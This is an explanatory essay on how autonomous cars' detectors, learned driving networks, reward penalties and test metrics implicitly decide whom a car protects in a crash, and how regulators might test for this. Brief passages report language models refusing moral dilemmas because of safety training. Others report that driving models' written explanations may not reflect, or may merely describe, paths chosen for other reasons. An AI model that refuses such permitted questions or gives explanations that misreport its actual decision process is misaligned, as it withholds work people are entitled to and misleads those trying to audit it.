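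Suppose a bull bar raises a pedestrian's risk of death in a crash from 4% to 5%. In 10,000 such crashes, 500 pedestrians die instead of 400, but no investigator can tell which 100 deaths the bar caused. A regulator can still restrict bull bars based on the totals. The same reasoning applies to a planner that passes slightly closer to cyclists to stay further from trucks, or a detector that recognises children slightly later. Courts are poorly suited to finding either effect because they examine one crash at a time.

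Hölzer points out that autonomous cars might also disadvantage poor or rural people if the cars are too expensive or do not operate where those people live. Suppose two districts each have 50 road deaths a year, and robotaxis cut the number to 30 in one district while the other has no service. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80 and nobody is worse off, but people in the second district now face a risk two-thirds higher than people in the first.

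That is a reason to extend the service, and perhaps to subsidise it, but a weak reason to hold it back. That changes if deaths in the second district rise, for example because a company tests less reliable cars there. Pedestrians on a robotaxi's route can also benefit, even if they can't afford a ride.

Too few pedestrians have been injured for a regulator to compare harm between groups by injuries per mile driven. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles. Suppose two groups of pedestrians are equally exposed to the cars, and one group's injury rate is twice the other's. A study would need about 70 injuries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Waymo's rate, that would take about 2.7 billion miles, or more than 13 years of driving at 50 million miles a quarter. If one group's rate were only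 20% higher, the study would need about 950 injuries and 37 billion miles.

Unequal injury rates would also not prove unequal detection, because older people are more easily hurt and children spend more time near schools. Tests of the detector are quicker and can hold distance, lighting and obstruction constant. The table shows how many different people each group would need for the same 80% chance.

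| Miss rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 24% and 44% | about 85 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |
| 1% and 1.2% | about 43,000 |

Existing image collections are large enough to reveal the age gap in research detectors but not the smaller gaps that might matter in a good commercial system. Using a more cautious method, Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point difference in average precision would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Samples shrink quickly when a study separates them by conditions such as weather. In the rainy images that Li and colleagues used, every detector's miss rate for children was a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the images included only about 20 children.

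A regulator should also set a maximum miss rate for each group instead of looking only at the gap between groups. In Li and colleagues' data, the gap between children and adults was about 17 percentage points for the detector PRNet and 21 for Faster R-CNN, but PRNet missed 61% of children and Faster R-CNN missed 26%. A rule that rewarded the smallest gap would favour the detector that misses far more children.

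Measuring how long detection takes would be more efficient than counting complete misses. If detection times have a standard deviation of about half a second, 44 people in each group would be enough to reveal that one group is detected 0.3 seconds later on average. Companies could run this test before a car enters service, with dummies of different heights stepping out from behind the same parked van.

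## Driving models with no written rule

Pedestrian detectors learn from examples, and newer driving software learns to choose a path the same way. In an end-to-end system, neural networks turn sensor data into a planned path, and no separate line of code specifies whom to protect when a crash is unavoidable. The developers' priorities still shape the system through the driving it copies, the penalties it receives in training and the tests it must pass.

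Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has also replaced many small models with a few large ones, but it keeps a separate check on the path they produce.

### From camera images to a path

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes its driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The first part is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. It receives about two seconds of video from two front cameras and the car's own recent movement, and writes a short explanation, for example that the car is slowing for a stop sign. A second network, the action expert, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and curvature for one tenth of a second. Together, the pairs define the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

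The action expert learns by copying drivers. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out the method. Developers take the action a that the driver took, mix it with random noise ε, and train the network to find its way back:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta, with target a − ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the driver's action). On the road, the network starts from noise and refines it in steps until it has a path. The formula contains no term for who was in danger, so at this stage the network's paths reflect the priorities of the drivers it copied.

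The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the car would have time to produce about eight new paths before the impact. But the network produces each path directly instead of scoring a list of candidates, so an investigator would have no scores for rejected paths to look up.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a similar division. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other people's movements and generates the car's path. Unlike a pure end-to-end system, Waymo's model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can use to check the path.

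### Whose driving the network copies

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argues that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. According to Teslarati, he thinks software trained on human driving learns human values from such cases.

This is plausible for puddles but much less so for unavoidable crashes, which are rare in recorded driving. Drivers who swerve in panic also reveal little about their values. And a model can learn indefensible habits from drivers, such as making Black pedestrians wait longer to cross.

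Developers also choose which driving the model copies. NVIDIA started with 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and selected 700,000 video segments to teach the model to explain its decisions. The people who labelled part of this collection removed illegal or unsafe driving. That is sensible, but it probably also removed some emergencies in which the driver had only bad options.

The selection used 16 types of situation. One covers yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, and another covers cases where the car doesn't yield to them because it has the right of way or they are letting it pass. None covers a choice between two collisions. The closest is "risky driving", in which the driver responds to a danger such as an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane.

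Waymo used to rely heavily on human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human mileage. When its evaluation software, the Critic, flags poor driving by a car, the company generates a better alternative and trains on that. The values in this data come largely from whoever defined "better", so Elluswamy's argument applies less well to Waymo.

### What the penalties reward

After copying drivers, a model can improve through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions in a simulator and receives a score. NVIDIA gives developers a sample scoring file with four terms:

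| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route | +1 |
| Any collision | −10 |
| Leaving the road | −5 |
| Distance from the recorded path | −0.01 |

It offers the file as a simple starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. As written, the file penalizes hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a truck. If the collision term is a plain yes or no, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, the penalty is also the same whether the car hits someone at 20 km/h or 50. The model still learns to brake, because braking prevents many collisions, but this term doesn't train it to reduce the speed of a crash it can't avoid.

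NVIDIA's default training method compares several attempts at the same scene and reinforces those that score above their average. If every attempt ends in a collision, each loses 10 points, so the penalty cancels out and the smaller terms in the score determine what the model learns.

In the three-path example, suppose for simplicity that every path ends in the collision it risks. Braking in lane and steering left then each carry a penalty of 10 points. If the simulator records steering into the wall only as leaving the road, the penalty is 5 and the model learns to hit the wall. If it records a collision as well, the penalty is 15 and the model learns to avoid the wall. A programmer who decides how the simulator classifies walls could therefore also determine whom the car protects.

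Developers can instead set different penalties for different collisions. Suppose a car that brakes in a straight line hits a pedestrian in 60% of simulated runs. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian, but another vehicle hits the car's side in 80% of runs. The average score for each manoeuvre is the chance of a collision multiplied by the penalty for that collision.

| Penalty for hitting the pedestrian | Penalty for a blow to the car's side | Average score, braking | Average score, swerving | What the model learns |
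|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −6 | −8 | Brake |
| 15 | 10 | −9 | −8 | Swerve |
| 15 | 12 | −9 | −9.6 | Brake |

The model learns to swerve only if the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is more than a third higher than the penalty for damage to the car's side. If the side-damage penalty is raised from 10 to 12, perhaps to protect the passengers better, the car no longer swerves to avoid the pedestrian.

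These penalties count collisions, not deaths. Suppose one in ten of the pedestrians hit would die, and one in 50 side impacts would kill someone. Braking would then lead to 60 deaths per 1,000 runs and swerving to 16. With equal penalties, the model learns to brake, which kills almost four times as many people. To reflect how often each kind of collision kills, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian would have to be five times the penalty for a side impact.

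A penalty is also less binding than a written rule. Training may include so few unavoidable crashes that the model never learns to respond to them in the way the penalties were meant to encourage. Its behaviour in such a crash then depends on what it learned from more common situations.

### What the tests count

Developers use tests to decide which version of a model to keep. NVIDIA tested *Alpamayo-R1* in 75 simulated scenes chosen for their dense traffic. The main score was the distance driven between incidents. An incident meant leaving the road or having a close encounter with another road user, and each simulation stopped at the first one. Two models could therefore get the same score even if one tended to hit pedestrians and the other walls.

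A second score left out incidents in which another vehicle came too close from behind. NVIDIA's public competition, announced in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, likewise counts only incidents for which the car is at fault. This is a fair way to judge driving skill, but it also sets a priority between the people at risk. If a model brakes as hard as possible for a pedestrian and a vehicle following closely hits the car from behind, the model's score does not drop, even though the car's passengers may be hurt.

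NVIDIA's larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. NVIDIA offers it to other developers for training smaller models for their cars. A smaller model that copies the larger one's driving paths may also copy priorities that neither company wrote down.

### The layer that can overrule the network

Some makers put a second system between the driving network and the car's controls. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path risks a collision. This layer also uses AI, so it is not simply a list of rules.

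NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end system with a conventional one that has separate perception, prediction and planning. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows the car following the end-to-end system's plan if it passes safety checks, or a fallback plan otherwise. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with this arrangement, though for now a human driver remains in charge.

In an unavoidable crash, every path risks a collision, so a layer that rejects all such paths would reject everything the network proposes. The fallback plan would then determine who is hit. If that plan is full braking, a car with a very sophisticated network would behave in the three-path example just like a car that always brakes in its lane. Neither company's description specifies what happens when no safe path exists.

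Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they do not meet its safety standard. Axios points out that this standard also favours Waymo, whose main advantage is its long record of testing. There is still a good argument for a check on the network, because it can make a strange mistake at any time and a crash cannot be undone.

### Training a model to share risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) tried to build moral priorities into the training. Their software learned in a simulator from 1,300 real traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded. At each step it chose a target speed, a sideways position and the time in which to reach them. Conventional software then turned these choices into steering and braking.

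The software earned points for progress and for reaching its destination. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Separately, it had to keep an ethical risk score below a limit. The score gave equal weight to three terms from the Munich planner, which were average risk, inequality of risk and the worst possible harm. A "selfish" version counted only the risk to its own car.

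In symbols, the software looked for a way of driving π that solved

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

where J is the expected reward, D the expected ethical cost and η the limit. The multiplier λ works like a fine that rises while the software exceeds the limit. Because the risk was close to zero in most moments of driving, Li and Okhrin also made the software practise more often on the dangerous ones.

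They then tested it on 75 new scenes. The table shows the average risks under the strictest limit and those for a standard version with no ethical cost.

| Version | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version did best for everybody. In one scene, the standard version squeezed past a cyclist despite heavy oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist. However, the selfish version achieved most of the reduction in risk to others, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting people. The simulations of the Munich planner showed the same pattern.

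The benefit also depended on details of the training unrelated to ethics. When Li and Okhrin removed either the network's memory of earlier moments or the extra practice on dangerous ones, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one. Results varied widely between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, they show that writing a moral formula into the training does not guarantee that the software will follow it.

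The study has other limits. The software received perfect information about the objects around it, and the researchers measured success with the same risk formulas they had used in training. Most of the scenes were conflicts that careful driving could resolve. In the three-path example, the penalties for hitting the pedestrian, hitting the cyclist and leaving the road are all 15, so they would not settle the choice. The ethical cost would be lowest for hitting the wall, but only because it counts collisions between road users and not collisions with walls.

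### Asking language models about crashes

Many driving models now contain a language model, so it may seem easier to ask one whom it would save. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave four language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The models' answers, like those of the website's visitors, generally favored people over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to follow these preferences more rigidly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the test to 52 models and found that the larger models' answers were fairly close to people's.

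Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He measured each model's nine preferences, such as young over old, and calculated their distance D from the human averages. With S as the number of parameters, the relationship was roughly:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human averages, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

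A model whose choices are closer to the average visitor's is not necessarily morally better. The averages favour executives over homeless people, but most people rejected that preference when they could ask for equal treatment. A model that ignored social status would therefore match the averages less closely, yet most people would probably prefer it.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In the tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, language models often refused to answer such dilemmas because of their safety training, which a moving car can't do. In *CARE Drive* (2026), a vision-language model stayed behind a cyclist in all 30 runs of a scene where experts recommended overtaking. Its decision shifted once the researchers added human reasons to its instructions.

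Some proposed systems would give a language model real influence over what a car does in a crash. *SACA* (2025) describes a system in which the model would select the collision-avoidance strategy, taking legal and ethical considerations into account. A language model's written answers would be better evidence about such a car, as long as the test used the same model and instructions as the car. But Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses its own to advise a faster system.

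### Whether the explanation controls the car

A driving model's explanations seem more useful than a chatbot's answers, but the path it plans may not depend on them. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning hardly changed the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan.

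*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this compares differently trained models and cannot show whether one model's path depends on the content of its reasoning. A direct test has to change only the reasoning text, keeping the model and the scene the same. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) ran such a test by inserting explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The models' paths were nearly identical as long as they had either the images or the car's recent motion, and the paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

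NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 during training when its explanation matched its path, which improved consistency between the two by 37%. This makes the explanations more useful, but the reward depends only on whether the text and path agree, so a model could earn it by choosing a path for other reasons and describing that path correctly. If the model explained that the car swerved to protect a pedestrian, that would therefore be weak evidence that it would do so again.

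### Inspecting a rule and testing a network

People can criticise a written rule before it hurts anyone. Goodall showed from a formula alone that minimising total harm could steer a car towards a cyclist because the cyclist was wearing a helmet, and Keeling found the problem with the minibus in the same way. Nobody could work out such results from the billions of numbers in a neural network. If German officials used their power to demand a manufacturer's software, they would also need its training penalties, its rules for selecting data and its list of tests.

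The German ban on weighing people by personal features is also harder to apply to a network. Engineers can leave age and sex out of a conventional planner's inputs, but an end-to-end model receives the camera image, which may show that a pedestrian is old, female or in a wheelchair. Any of this could affect the car's path. Testing for this would take paired simulations, like those suggested for detectors.

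Such tests could cover more than personal features. A regulator could stage thousands of versions of the three-path example, with and without an occupant, and record whom the car hits and how fast. If the car never steered at the cyclist in 3,000 versions, the regulator could be 95% confident only that it would do so in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar crashes. The regulator would learn little from this about crashes unlike those in the test. The result also might not apply after the next software update, because retraining can change a network's behaviour unintentionally.

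Learned driving models may prevent more crashes. Waymo's cars, which have a low crash rate, rely heavily on such models, though with a separate check on their paths. A rule for choosing whom to protect in a crash would change total deaths very little, even on generous assumptions, so it would make no sense to accept many more crashes in order to have a rule that people can read.

Developers could leave ordinary driving to the network and still write a public rule for crash choices into the layer that checks the network's planned paths. The rule would take over only when that layer found no safe path left, and by then the network would already have set the car's speed.
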